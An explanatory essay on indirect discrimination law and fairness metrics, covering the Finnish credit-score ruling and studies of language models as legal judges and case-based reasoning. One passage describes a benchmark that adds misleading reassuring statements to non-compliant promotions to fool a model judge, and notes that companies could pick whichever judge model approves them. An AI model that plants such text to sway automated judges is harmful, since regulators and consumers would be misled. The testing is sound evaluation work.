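E[ε | G = g, X = x] = E[ε | X = x], for every group g and every value x

In other words, among people with the same legitimate facts, the model should not overestimate one group's risk more than another's. Because ε is p̂ minus p, the gap between the two sides of the condition can be written as:

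gap in errors = gap in predictions − gap in true probabilities

If the true probabilities are equal on average across groups, the last term is zero. The gap in errors then equals the gap in predictions, and the condition reduces to conditional statistical parity, applied to predicted probabilities instead of selections.

Suppose a model predicts that 20% of Finnish speakers and 10% of Swedish speakers with the same income and debts will default. If the true figure is 12% for both groups, the model overestimates the risk of Finnish speakers by 8 points and underestimates that of Swedish speakers by 2, so the 10-point gap in its predictions is entirely error. If the true figures are 17% and 10%, the model overestimates the risk of Finnish speakers by 3 points and is right about Swedish speakers, so 7 of the 10 points reflect a real difference.

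Nobody can observe a person's true probability of default. A lender sees only whether the person repaid, and someone who repaid could have had a risk of 5% or 40%. Average risk is easier to estimate. If many similar Finnish speakers borrow and 12% default, their average true risk was probably close to 12%. But this works only for people who received loans. A lender in this example that rejected anyone with a predicted risk above 15% would accept the Swedish speakers and reject the Finnish speakers, so it would never collect the repayment data that could expose its mistake. It could learn more by lending to a random sample of people just above the cut-off, though it would lose money on some of those loans.

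Even with perfect data, someone must still decide which facts belong in X, as with conditional demographic disparity, and whether a true difference justifies the disadvantage. The second question arose with the Greek height rule, which involved no estimation error. Conditional estimation parity can therefore identify one bad reason for a disparity, but satisfying it does not establish objective justification.

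### The Finnish credit decision

In July 2015, a man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit. He spoke Finnish and lived in a sparsely populated area. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, refused him, although neither its records nor the credit register showed any missed payments. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company had not looked into his income or finances. It relied on a score from an outside provider, who gave people points based on how common bad credit records were in the groups they belonged to.

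Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled against the company in March 2018, in its decision 216/2017. Sargeant and Magnusson, who use the case to illustrate their framework, list race among the scoring system's variables but replace it with gender in their later analysis. Gender is correct, as shown by a statement from Kirsi Pimiä, the ombudsman who brought the case. Her statement, published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, gives the grounds as native language, gender, young age and living in a sparsely populated area.

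| Variable | Effect on the applicant | Why the tribunal rejected its use |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Men received fewer points, and he would have got the credit as a woman | The law bars gender as an actuarial factor in financial services |
| First language | Finnish speakers received fewer points, and he would have got the credit as a Swedish speaker | In practice it separated people on ethnic lines, without a compelling reason |
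| Age | His young age counted against him | It might be relevant for young people with little credit history, but was not justified here |
| Place of residence | He scored lower than someone in a more urban area | The bank had no evidence that area figures showed an individual's ability to repay |

The company passed the first step of the defence because the tribunal accepted that lenders operate for profit and that checking creditworthiness is a legitimate aim. But the tribunal understood creditworthiness to mean the applicant's own credit behaviour, history, income and assets, and did not accept a score based only on the behaviour of other people. Income, spending, debts, savings and type of employment contract would have been better evidence. The company had not asked for any income information, which would weaken any argument that detailed checks are difficult for a small online purchase.

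Conditional estimation parity fits place of residence well, because a rural address may make a reliable borrower look risky, but it fits language less well. Sargeant and Magnusson reason that the difference in scores between the language groups must be estimation error, since the tribunal saw no legitimate difference in their creditworthiness. This substitutes a legal finding for the true probabilities. The tribunal decided that the lender had no acceptable reason to separate people by language, which doesn't establish that the groups repay at the same rate.

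The framework works least well for gender. According to AlgorithmWatch, men defaulted more often than women, so a model could use gender to estimate the difference correctly and satisfy conditional estimation parity, but this use of gender would still be unlawful. Sargeant and Magnusson suggest that the legal ban keeps gender out of the true model of default, but the ban does not change who repays. Their separate category of protected variables, which the law excludes even if they are predictive, better explains why using gender is unlawful.

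The case is also an imperfect example of indirect discrimination. The score explicitly used gender, age and language, and Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021) reports that the tribunal found direct multiple discrimination. The bank could still argue that its treatment was justified, because Finnish law allows that defence for some direct differences in treatment. UK law provides no such general defence for direct sex or race discrimination, so a British court would not weigh the usefulness of gender in the score against the harm to men. An indirect discrimination claim would more naturally concern place of residence, if a protected group were overrepresented in low-scoring areas.

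Removing a protected variable does not necessarily help the group expected to benefit. In the Finnish score, the use of gender had benefited women. *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?* (Andreeva, 2019) likewise cautions that barring gender from credit decisions does not necessarily benefit women. An evaluator should measure how the change affects each group.

The tribunal prohibited Svea Ekonomi from continuing the practice and backed the order with a conditional fine of €100,000. The company's country manager objected that no outside body should define its credit criteria and that the whole industry used similar methods. The company said it would appeal but did not.

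Lenders in Finland now have a better alternative to scores based on group averages than they had in 2015. The *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers' creditworthiness* (2026) by FIN-FSA, the country's financial supervisor, found that every lender it examined used the Positive Credit Register, which contains data on people's income and loans. This makes it harder to argue that a score based on group averages is necessary. But the review found that some lenders had never assessed whether their scoring criteria complied with equality law. In another assessment, FIN-FSA found that some lenders used gender or native language to judge credit risk.

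### Nationality in Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax office used a risk model to select applications for childcare benefits for closer checks, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that this was discriminatory and therefore an unfair use of personal data. The authority was applying data protection law, but its reasoning resembles the necessity step. The tax office had a legitimate interest in preventing wrongful payments, but a foreign parent's entitlement depended on living in the Netherlands lawfully, so the office could have checked residence status instead. That would have identified applicants who did not meet that condition without treating every foreign applicant as a higher risk.

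## Language models as judges of legal standards

An evaluator can measure how much accuracy a company would lose by switching to a less discriminatory model, but that measurement isn't enough to determine whether the law requires the switch. A tribunal decides that by reading the evidence and applying words such as "necessary" and "proportionate". A language model can also read the evidence, apply those words and write out reasons, so it might make the judgments that can't be made with fairness metrics alone. Researchers use the term *model judge* for a language model that decides whether a system or output meets a stated standard.

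Developers already use model judges to grade large numbers of chatbot answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Relying on one in a discrimination audit involves four assumptions:

- its verdicts agree with those of experts;
- its verdicts stay the same when someone changes a detail that should make no difference;
- the file it receives contains what the decision requires;
- its verdict carries some authority.

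### Legal alignment

Some of the optimism about model judges comes from legal alignment, a field that uses law to guide how AI systems behave. *Law Informs Code* (2022) gives an economic reason to expect models to handle standards well. A standard takes people more work to apply than a rule because they have to work out what it requires each time. For an AI system, most of that work comes earlier, when developers train the system and check what it has learned. The system can then apply the standard with little further work to situations that nobody listed in advance. Court decisions are a starting point because they show case by case what a standard means.

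*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) explored the idea through fiduciary duty, the duty to act in someone else's interests. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) widened it into a research agenda that covers legal rules, principles and methods. If the economic argument is right, model judges could remove the main drawback of standards, which kept Maria-Eleni Kalliri in court for fourteen years. But the argument assumes that developers can check whether a model has learned a standard, and this is hard when human judges disagree about what the standard requires.

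*Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sorts a user's request into one of five themes, including discrimination, and gives the model the matching articles of the French penal code. The model then criticises its first answer in light of those articles and revises it. On 1,000 requests designed to provoke harmful answers, the method reduced the share of harmful answers by 52 to 59 percentage points, depending on the model. This reduction was about 10 points larger than that of a similar method using principles written for the purpose.

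Those figures come from a model judge, GPT-5, which rated 81% of one model's unrevised answers as harmful. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 94% of the same answers harmful. Both sets of ratings showed a large improvement after revision, so the choice of judge affected the size of the result more than its direction.

The method checks one answer at a time, which limits its use for detecting indirect discrimination. The letter that returned Kalliri's application would have looked unobjectionable by itself, because it applied the same minimum height to everyone. A model judge could find the problem only if it also had a file about the practice and the people it affected.

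### Agreement with experts

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on European Court of Human Rights cases about Article 10 of the European Convention, which protects freedom of expression. In these cases, the Court asks in turn whether the state interfered with expression, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it pursued a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. The last two questions resemble the defence of objective justification in discrimination law.

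The researchers collected 30 recent cases and gave GPT-5.4 the facts and national law from each judgment, about 5,000 words on average. The model had to write an assessment of each case and predict whether the Court had found a violation. One prompt gave little guidance, another set out the four steps as a legal expert would apply them, and a third used steps the model had drawn from the Court's official guide. The main results cover 22 of the cases.

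GPT-5.4 predicted 82% of outcomes correctly with little guidance and 77% with either set of steps. But the Court had found a violation in 77% of the cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would also have scored 77%, one case short of the model's best result. The state won only about five of the cases, too few to tell whether the model can recognise a justified restriction.

The model's written reasoning looked better than its predictions. Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, rated how fully each answer covered the four steps. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average rating was 3.95 when the model had little guidance and 4.45 when it was given the expert's steps. The model never cited a paragraph that did not exist, and it found more than 80% of the available facts on which the Court had relied. However, the ratings barely correlated with whether the prediction was correct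 (0.08). An auditor therefore can't assume that a court would agree with a model's conclusion just because its opinion is thorough and well organised.

An earlier study found a similar difference between legal knowledge and legal judgment. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models did well enough on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written judgment. When model judges graded the exam, their assessments often differed from the official committee's.

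### Reliability and validity

Raina and colleagues also had three other models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, grade GPT-5.4's assessments. This let them separate reliability, which is whether repeated measurements agree, from validity, which is whether they measure the right thing. For example, a tape measure missing its first two centimetres is reliable but not valid. It would have put Kalliri at 1.70 m every time, wrongly showing that she met the Greek height requirement.

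Raina and colleagues measured agreement among graders with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On how fully the assessments covered the steps, alpha was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students. But each model's grades correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). The researchers conclude that the models share their own pattern of grading, and that their agreement with one another does not make them a substitute for people.

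The conclusion is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than those numbers suggest. The students gave scores within one point of each other 87% of the time. Their alpha was low largely because almost all their scores were near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to agree about. That also limits how well anyone could match their average. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student, a standard formula gives:

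reliability of three students' average = (3 × 0.09) / (1 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 0.23

highest expected correlation with that average = √0.23 ≈ 0.48

Even a perfect grader would be expected to reach only about 0.48, so GPT-5.5's 0.33 is closer to the ceiling than it looks. The study shows that agreement among models can't establish that they are right, but it provides much less evidence about how far their grades were from good legal judgment.

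### When the experts disagree

Testing a model judge also requires a correct answer, and experts may not agree on one. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026) had three trained examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam, with the same questions, official grading rules and reference answers.

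On the ten answers with clear grading rules, the examiners had an alpha of 0.75, and so did a core group of three leading models. This is good evidence that models can apply a legal standard consistently when the rules for applying it are spelled out.

The other five answers concerned the authority of a company director. The grading rules did not specify how to grade a candidate who reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive exception in the code. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 scored them in or near the majority's range, and none consistently graded like the third examiner.

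One examiner's minority view on one exam question is limited evidence for a general claim. But the same pattern could appear elsewhere if developers choose the model judge that agrees most with the average expert, since this tends to rule out models that take a minority position.

Minority positions can later become the law. The Greek Council of State found the height rule justified in 2008 and decided against it in 2021. A model judge selected for its agreement with the 2008 majority would have favoured a position that the same court later abandoned.

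A court's final decision settles the case for the parties, but it may be a poor label for testing a model on an open question because it records only "justified" or "not justified", without showing how close the case was. If six of nine experts would find a practice disproportionate, a model judge that reports about 67% confidence in that finding describes the state of the law better than one that reports 99%, even though both agree with the majority.

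### Following the law and using judgment

Judges can also respond to things that the law treats as irrelevant. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had used in an experiment on 31 US federal judges. Some versions made the defendant more sympathetic, and some made the lower court's decision consistent with precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy, as law students had done, while the federal judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model act more like the judges, but none succeeded.

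A second experiment compared GPT-5 with human judges on which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of an April 2026 lecture by Posner, the judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the model applied the law consistently and without mistakes. The judges followed the law somewhat more often when it was a rule than when it was a standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-5 followed rules and standards equally often.

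In these results, GPT-4o was better than the human judges at ignoring a defendant's likeability, which should not decide an appeal. This supports the assumption that model judges can ignore irrelevant details. But it also made GPT-4o agree with the human judges less, which weakens the assumption that models rule as human judges do.

Posner and Saran do not think this makes the model a better judge. They see the "apparent weakness" of human judges as a strength, because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome (quoted in Norton and Rapoport 2025). A party who would have won under the rule may reasonably object to such a departure.

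*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) found the same rigidity on a larger scale. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, across about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice, whereas people balanced the two. Asking the models to predict what a judge would do made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

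Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) report a more favourable result in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*. They asked 115 people and four models whether someone had broken a rule, such as a restaurant's "no dogs" rule introduced to stop noisy pets disturbing customers. A quiet guide dog breaks the rule's wording but not its purpose, while a squawking parrot does the reverse. Both people and models gave weight to wording and purpose, and the models did so even for scenarios written after their training data ended. Later experiments brought the study's total to 13 models and showed that this result did not depend on how the researchers phrased their instructions.

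The two findings are compatible because asking what a rule is for helps establish what it means, while Katz and Zamir tested whether a decision-maker will set the law aside.

The experiments on sympathy and on guide dogs do not fit proportionality well, because the law itself requires the judge to balance competing interests. Someone who follows *Homer* strictly still has to compare what the employer gained from requiring a law degree with what Homer lost, and neither experiment shows how well a model makes that comparison. The Strasbourg study comes closer to showing this. The students in that study found the largest shortcomings in the necessity step.

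### Changes that should make no difference

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires financial promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading", and its Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A promotion can include every required warning and still mislead people, so a checklist can't determine whether it meets either standard. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) presents Principle-Bench, a test of how well automated methods apply the two standards to cryptoasset promotions.

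Principle-Bench has 168 scenarios: 100 originals, 30 reworded versions, 28 versions with added phrases designed to mislead the judge, and 10 borderline cases. Sarkar summarised public FCA material and had gpt-oss:120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, write the scenarios. Each request specified whether the promotion should comply, and that target became the correct answer. The same model then served as the main judge.

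On the original scenarios, the judge was right 96% of the time about "fair, clear and not misleading" and 74% of the time about the Consumer Duty. Counting keywords was right only slightly more than half the time. Some of the judge's errors on the Consumer Duty may be easy to fix, because it usually ranked promotions correctly but put the pass mark in the wrong place. Given a random compliant promotion and a random non-compliant one, it gave the compliant one the better score about 98% of the time.

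Sarkar then added reassuring statements, such as "Client can absorb a total loss", to promotions that did not comply. Accuracy on the Consumer Duty fell from 74% to 27%, while accuracy on the other standard fell only from 96% to 92%. There were only 28 altered scenarios across both standards, so 27% probably means 4 correct answers out of 15. On that assumption, the margin of error puts accuracy between about 11% and 52%, so the decline is large but its exact size is uncertain.

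Methods that score a text by its similarity to examples reached 67% on the same altered promotions, but they did no better than chance on the originals. They withstood the added statements only because they could not use them as evidence.

Sarkar also ran a second judge, kimi-k2.6, from a different developer. Cohen's kappa measures how often two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

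Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.16 on the altered Consumer Duty promotions. On the originals, it was 0.49 for the Consumer Duty and 0.85 for the other standard. For example, two judges who each approve 80% of promotions would agree on 68% by chance, so if they agree on 73%, kappa is 0.05 / 0.32, or about 0.16.

Sarkar attributes the weakness to the models rather than the scenarios. Low agreement shows that the two models reacted differently to the same text, but not which of them was right. The correct answers come from one author's instructions to a model, and no outside expert checked them. They also depend on the added statements changing nothing. If a customer really could absorb a total loss, the promotion might do less harm.

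Someone would have to check whether the statement was true, and neither judge could do that from the text. A similar statement in a discrimination case would be an employer's claim that no less discriminatory alternative exists. The employer has to prove that claim, so it should count for little without evidence.

The order of questions can also affect a model's judgments. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, tested four small models on 49 examples of compliance with requirements that included the EU's AI Act and data protection law. The models agreed with the reference answers between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. These models are small enough to run on a laptop, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models, but a company might choose a small model to keep its data private.

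A company can also change the verdict by choosing a different model as the judge. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, gave models identical scenarios in which breaking a contract would be economically efficient. One model recommended a breach 3.9% of the time and another 100%. Telling the models to act as attorneys made some more willing to recommend a breach and others less willing. In a discrimination audit, a company could try several judges and report the one that approved its system, just as it could pick a favourable fairness metric. To prevent this, the company should have to name the model and publish the prompt before seeing any verdicts.

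### What the file leaves out

The Strasbourg study shows how a capable model can err when it lacks a relevant document. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, about restrictions on printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners, GPT-5.4 wrote that the evidence strongly supported a finding that the restriction was unlawful, but then continued through the remaining steps without a firm conclusion. It had given weight to a lower Turkish court's decision that Türkiye's Constitutional Court had overturned. The parties had never disputed that the restriction had a legal basis, but the model did not receive the submissions that showed this.

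The Strasbourg court found the restriction proportionate because letters and messages can be hidden among large numbers of loose pages, and checking every page would overburden prison staff. Officially published books do not create the same problem. GPT-5.4 missed this distinction and scored 2 out of 5 for its proportionality analysis. Raina and colleagues suggest that the court relied on tacit knowledge of what makes a prison workable. Unlike a human judge, a model judge that receives a fixed file also can't ask the prison how it checks post unless someone builds that step into the process.

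In other respects the model had an easier task than a court. Its facts came from the judgment, so the judges had already heard both sides and decided what mattered. A company that audits its own hiring system has no such summary and would have to assemble the file itself. It might leave out a cheaper test that it never tried, or complaints from rejected applicants. A model judge could then correctly find no sign of an alternative in the file, even though the file was incomplete.

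A model might still help with this problem by suggesting alternatives. Given the Greek height rule and a description of police work, it could propose a fitness test, and the police could then find out whether it would work. The model would not need to be right about the law for this use. Since a tribunal must consider alternatives that someone suggests, even an imperfect list could help a claimant.

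### Authority

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) reply to scholars and judges who have proposed using language models to interpret contracts and statutes, or even decide whole cases. They argue that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers and a model's output lacks the legitimacy of a judge's opinion.

Eric Alston and William Lehr give a reason why better models might not change this. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), they identify three kinds of case in which judges have to engage directly with contested values. Indirect discrimination law supplies examples of each:

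- *Novelty.* Facts arise that the law did not anticipate, such as a video-interview tool that scores candidates' accents.
- *Imprecision.* Everyone accepts the facts, but they do not determine which side of the legal line the case falls on, as in *Seymour-Smith*.
- *Incommensurability.* The judge has to weigh things that have no common measure, such as the needs of a police force and women's exclusion from it.

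When neither the facts nor the law settles a case, a model can't earn authority by being more accurate than a judge. Defenders of model judges may be right that people have no formula for such cases either, and that a model could weigh the same considerations, but someone still has to make the choice and answer for it. Posner said in his lecture that in a close case he wanted a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it", the University of Chicago Law School reports.

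Posner also doubts that a model's stated reasons are the ones behind its decision, which matters for appeals. The UK Supreme Court could correct the employment tribunal in *Homer* because the tribunal's reasons revealed its mistake about the test. If a model's stated reasons played no part in its verdict, correcting them might not correct the verdict. GPT-5.4 generated thousands of tokens of internal reasoning for a typical Strasbourg case, and the researchers could see almost none of it. Human judges may also conceal their motives, as Posner acknowledges, but appeals and professional duties constrain them.

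People can give an automated decision some authority by agreeing to it. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform for settling disputes, and the parties to a contract could choose to use such a service. A rejected job applicant has not agreed to accept the decisions of the employer's model judge.

How much authority a model's verdict needs depends on how the company uses it. A finding that a file contains no evidence about alternatives needs little authority, because anyone can check the file. But if the company uses the verdict to dismiss a complaint, the applicant loses out because of a judgment that nobody authorised the model to make.

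### A test for indirect discrimination

None of these studies tests whether a model can decide a claim of indirect discrimination. The Strasbourg study covered Article 10, while the Convention's ban on discrimination is in Article 14. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024) is closer in subject. It is a benchmark for predicting outcomes in UK employment tribunals, which hear discrimination claims as well as disputes about unpaid wages and many other matters. But a correct prediction that the claimant wins would not show that a model had assessed proportionality.

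Developers have also released stronger successors to most of the models in these studies (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4), so the accuracy figures probably understate what current models can do. However, stronger models still cannot consider submissions they were not given, and new tests are needed to find out whether they are harder to mislead.

Discrimination lawyers would write perhaps 100 new case files. Famous cases such as *Kalliri* would be unsuitable because Raina and colleagues found in early experiments that models had memorised well-known judgments. Each file would describe the contested practice, the affected group, the comparison pool, the raw counts, the practice's aim, the evidence that it serves that aim, any alternatives suggested or tried, and what rejected people lose. It would also include both sides' submissions and some irrelevant documents.

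Published tribunal judgments could help the lawyers choose realistic facts. *Automatic Information Extraction From Employment Tribunal Judgements Using Large Language Models* (2024) used models to extract facts, claims and outcomes from such judgments, although some of the claims it extracted were wrong. But a judgment describes the facts as the tribunal saw them after deciding what mattered, so the lawyers should not copy that account into the test file.

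**A finding for each element.** *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) uses a format in which the judge answers "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every rule and then gives an overall verdict. In that format, breaking any applicable rule is enough for a violation. Indirect discrimination has a different structure:

unlawful = practice applied AND group disadvantage AND personal disadvantage AND NOT justified

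justified = legitimate aim AND suitable AND necessary AND balanced

A simple program can work out the overall verdict from the separate findings and flag any model whose own verdict contradicts them. How the program should treat a finding of "unsure" depends on the burden of proof. In UK and EU law, the claimant loses if the tribunal is unsure about the disadvantage, and the employer loses if it is unsure about necessity. In the United States, where the plaintiff has to produce a less discriminatory alternative, the same uncertainty would favour the employer. The test therefore has to state which country's law applies.

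**Pairs of files that differ in one respect.** Some changes should alter the finding and others should not:

| Change to the file | What a good judge would do |
|---|---|
| Replace the correct comparison pool with one that leaves out the people who benefited from the practice | Reject the new pool |
| Swap "men" and "women" throughout the figures | Find a disadvantage of the same size for the other sex |
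| Add the employer's unsupported claim that no alternative exists | Keep its finding on necessity |
| Add a well-run trial in which the suggested alternative failed | Become more willing to find the practice necessary |
| Change what rejected people lose from a short interview to a home | Require a stronger justification |

The first change recreates the dispute over the pool in *Allonby*. Swapping men and women should not affect the size of the disadvantage but, for the reason Advocate General Kokott gave in *YS v NK*, it may affect justification if the file also includes a statement that one sex earns less.

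When the employer's claim is unsupported, the claimant's submissions should name a plausible alternative, because under *Essop* claimants are expected to challenge such assertions. The trial evidence is just as important, because a judge that ignored everything employers said would pass the test with the unsupported claim but fail the one with the trial. A judge that never made a particular mistake in 100 pairs could still have a true error rate of up to about 3%.

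**Calibration against a panel.** Nine experienced discrimination lawyers or former tribunal judges would decide every file separately, before discussing it. The model would report its confidence in each finding, and the evaluator would compare that confidence with the share of experts who made the same finding. One suitable measure is the average squared difference between the model's confidence, p, and the answer of a randomly chosen expert, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If a share q of the experts say yes:

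expected error = q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

If 60% of the experts say yes, a model with 60% confidence in yes has an expected error of 0.24, and a model with 95% confidence has an expected error of 0.36. The measure therefore penalises a model that agrees with the majority but is too confident on a question that divides the experts.

The evaluator should also check calibration separately for different kinds of case. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats familiar biases, such as favouring longer answers, as miscalibration within particular groups of cases. It corrects the judge's confidence in all those groups together, which also made the judge more accurate at predicting which of two answers people would prefer. In a discrimination test, the groups could include age claims, disability claims and files in which the employer wrote much more than the claimant.

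The report should give the panel's own level of agreement and the score of a program that always gives the most common answer, because the Strasbourg results would have looked much better without that comparison. A panel of nine is still so small that if it splits six to three on one file, anywhere from about 35% to 88% of all similar experts could agree with the majority. The evaluator should therefore assess calibration across all the files and not draw conclusions from any single one.

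## Judging a system by comparison with decided cases

A model judge applies words such as "necessary" directly to a file. Lawyers often start instead by asking which decided case the new one most resembles. *Case-based evaluation* does the same for AI systems, assessing a new situation by its similarity to decided ones. The approach suits a law without thresholds, because a judge can say that one rule is harder to defend than another without saying how much disadvantage is too much.

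### Factors and distinctions

HYPO, a program by Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley, generated arguments about trade secrets by comparing a new dispute with earlier ones. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* introduces a collection of the research that grew out of it. A later system, CATO, describes each case by its *factors*, which are typical patterns of fact that favour one side. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) lists all 26 of CATO's factors, 13 for each side. For example, the plaintiff has a stronger case if it took security measures, and the defendant has a stronger case if anyone could have learned the secret by taking the product apart.

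The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) uses the *Yokana* case, which the plaintiff lost, as an example. A former employee had taken development materials along, which was the one factor that favoured the plaintiff. Two factors favoured the defendant: the plaintiff had told outsiders about the product, and the information could have been reverse-engineered.

HYPO generates arguments in three steps. Suppose a new plaintiff has also told outsiders about a product that rivals could reverse-engineer. The defendant first cites *Yokana*. The plaintiff responds by arguing that it took security measures, unlike the company in *Yokana*, or by citing a similar case that a plaintiff won. The defendant then replies.

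Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, define a *distinction* as a difference that makes the precedent a worse guide. Either the side that won the precedent had a strength that the same side lacks in the new case, or the side that lost lacked a strength that it has in the new case. A distinction matters less if another fact supports the same point. A plaintiff who never asked anyone to sign a confidentiality agreement might point to locked files as evidence of equal care. A *significant distinction* is one that the other side can't offset with such a fact.

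### When a precedent binds

The philosopher John Horty proposed two exact accounts of when a court must follow a precedent. Under the *result model*, as *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains, a precedent forces an outcome if every difference makes the new case at least as strong for the side that won before. Let W be the factors that favoured the winner in the precedent and L those that favoured the loser. W′ and L′ are the factors favouring the same two sides in the new case. The precedent binds if:

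W ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". *Yokana* binds a court if the new defendant has both of the old defendant's factors and the new plaintiff has no factor beyond the stolen materials. If the new plaintiff had also taken security measures, that would be a new factor in the plaintiff's favor, and the court could decide either way.

In the *reason model*, the earlier court also gives a reason, R, which may include only some of the winner's factors. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as the special case in which R includes all of them. The condition becomes:

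R ⊆ W′ and L′ ⊆ L

If the *Yokana* court had said that telling outsiders was enough by itself, its decision would also bind in a case where nobody could reverse-engineer the product. A decision binds more later cases when its stated reason relies on fewer facts. Horty's *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* treats precedents as a shared ranking of reasons that later courts may add to but not contradict.

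### A screener that marks down employment gaps

Suppose a company's CV screener deducts points for any employment gap longer than six months. Among applicants, 30% of women and 12% of men have such a gap, mostly because of childcare. Weerts and colleagues give the similar example of setting new employees' pay by their past salaries, which could be indirect sex discrimination because it tends to perpetuate the pay gap. Assume a rejected applicant has shown a particular disadvantage, so the dispute is about justification.

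The table describes the screener and four decided cases by four factors. C means a factor favours the claimant, E means it favours the employer or lender, and a dash means the coder left it out.

| Case | Individual assessment | Evidence that the criterion matters | Alternatives | Harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek height rule (2021) | None (C) | Weak (C) | Fitness test not used (C) | No police career (C) | Not justified |
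| German height rule (2018) | None (C) | Scientific study (E) | – | No police career (C) | Justified |
| Homer's degree requirement | None (C) | – | No exemption for existing staff (C) | Kept job, lost top grade (E) | Not justified |
| Finnish credit score (residence) | None (C) | None (C) | Income not checked (C) | Lost credit for one purchase (E) | Not justified |
| Employment-gap screener | None (C) | Study of past recruits (E) | Never asked applicants about gaps (C) | Lost one interview (E) | ? |

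The applicant would cite Homer's case. Both employers applied a fixed criterion without looking at the person, both left an obvious alternative untried, and neither dismissed anyone. The company would answer with a study showing that recruits with gaps took longer to reach their sales targets. That is a new factor in its favour, so Homer's case does not bind.

The company would cite the German case, in which evidence outweighed the lack of individual assessment and the loss of a career. The applicant would answer that the company could have asked people to explain their gaps. That is a new factor in her favour, so the German case doesn't bind either, and on this coding the precedents don't settle the result.

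Small changes to the table would settle it:

- Without the column for alternatives, nothing distinguishes the German case in the applicant's favour, and the company wins.
- Without the column for evidence, the screener matches Homer's case exactly, and the applicant wins.
- A coder could fill the dash in the German row with a C, since a police force can always test fitness directly. The untried alternative would then no longer distinguish the two cases, and the company wins.

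None of these changes alters anything about the screener. They reflect opinions about which facts matter and how to read an old judgment.

Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Precedential Constraint*, argue for comparing cases one issue at a time, which they think reflects legal practice better than comparing whole cases. Their method gives yet another result. On suitability, the German case supports the company, because both defendants had evidence. On necessity, Homer's case supports the applicant, if the missing exemption was what persuaded the tribunal. The company has to succeed on both issues, so it would then lose.

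### Coding the facts

Most of the judgment therefore goes into filling in the table. Evidence varies in strength, and someone has to decide whether a study of 40 recruits is strong enough for an E. In *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson place this decision before precedent has any effect, since a court first turns the facts into factors and then compares cases. A company that gets its weak study coded as evidence has won much of the argument before the court compares any cases. *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint* (2025) answers a related criticism, that formal models ignore how strongly the facts establish a factor, by treating some factors as matters of degree, but someone still has to assign the degree.

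Language models could help with the reading, but the evidence for this is thin. Zhang and Ashley found that a simple classifier could detect all 26 CATO factors almost perfectly from the internal activity of three small open models. But a classifier using only words and word pairs also did almost perfectly. Another model had written each passage, two to four sentences long, to express a particular factor. A real judgment contains many factors, and the parties dispute some of them.

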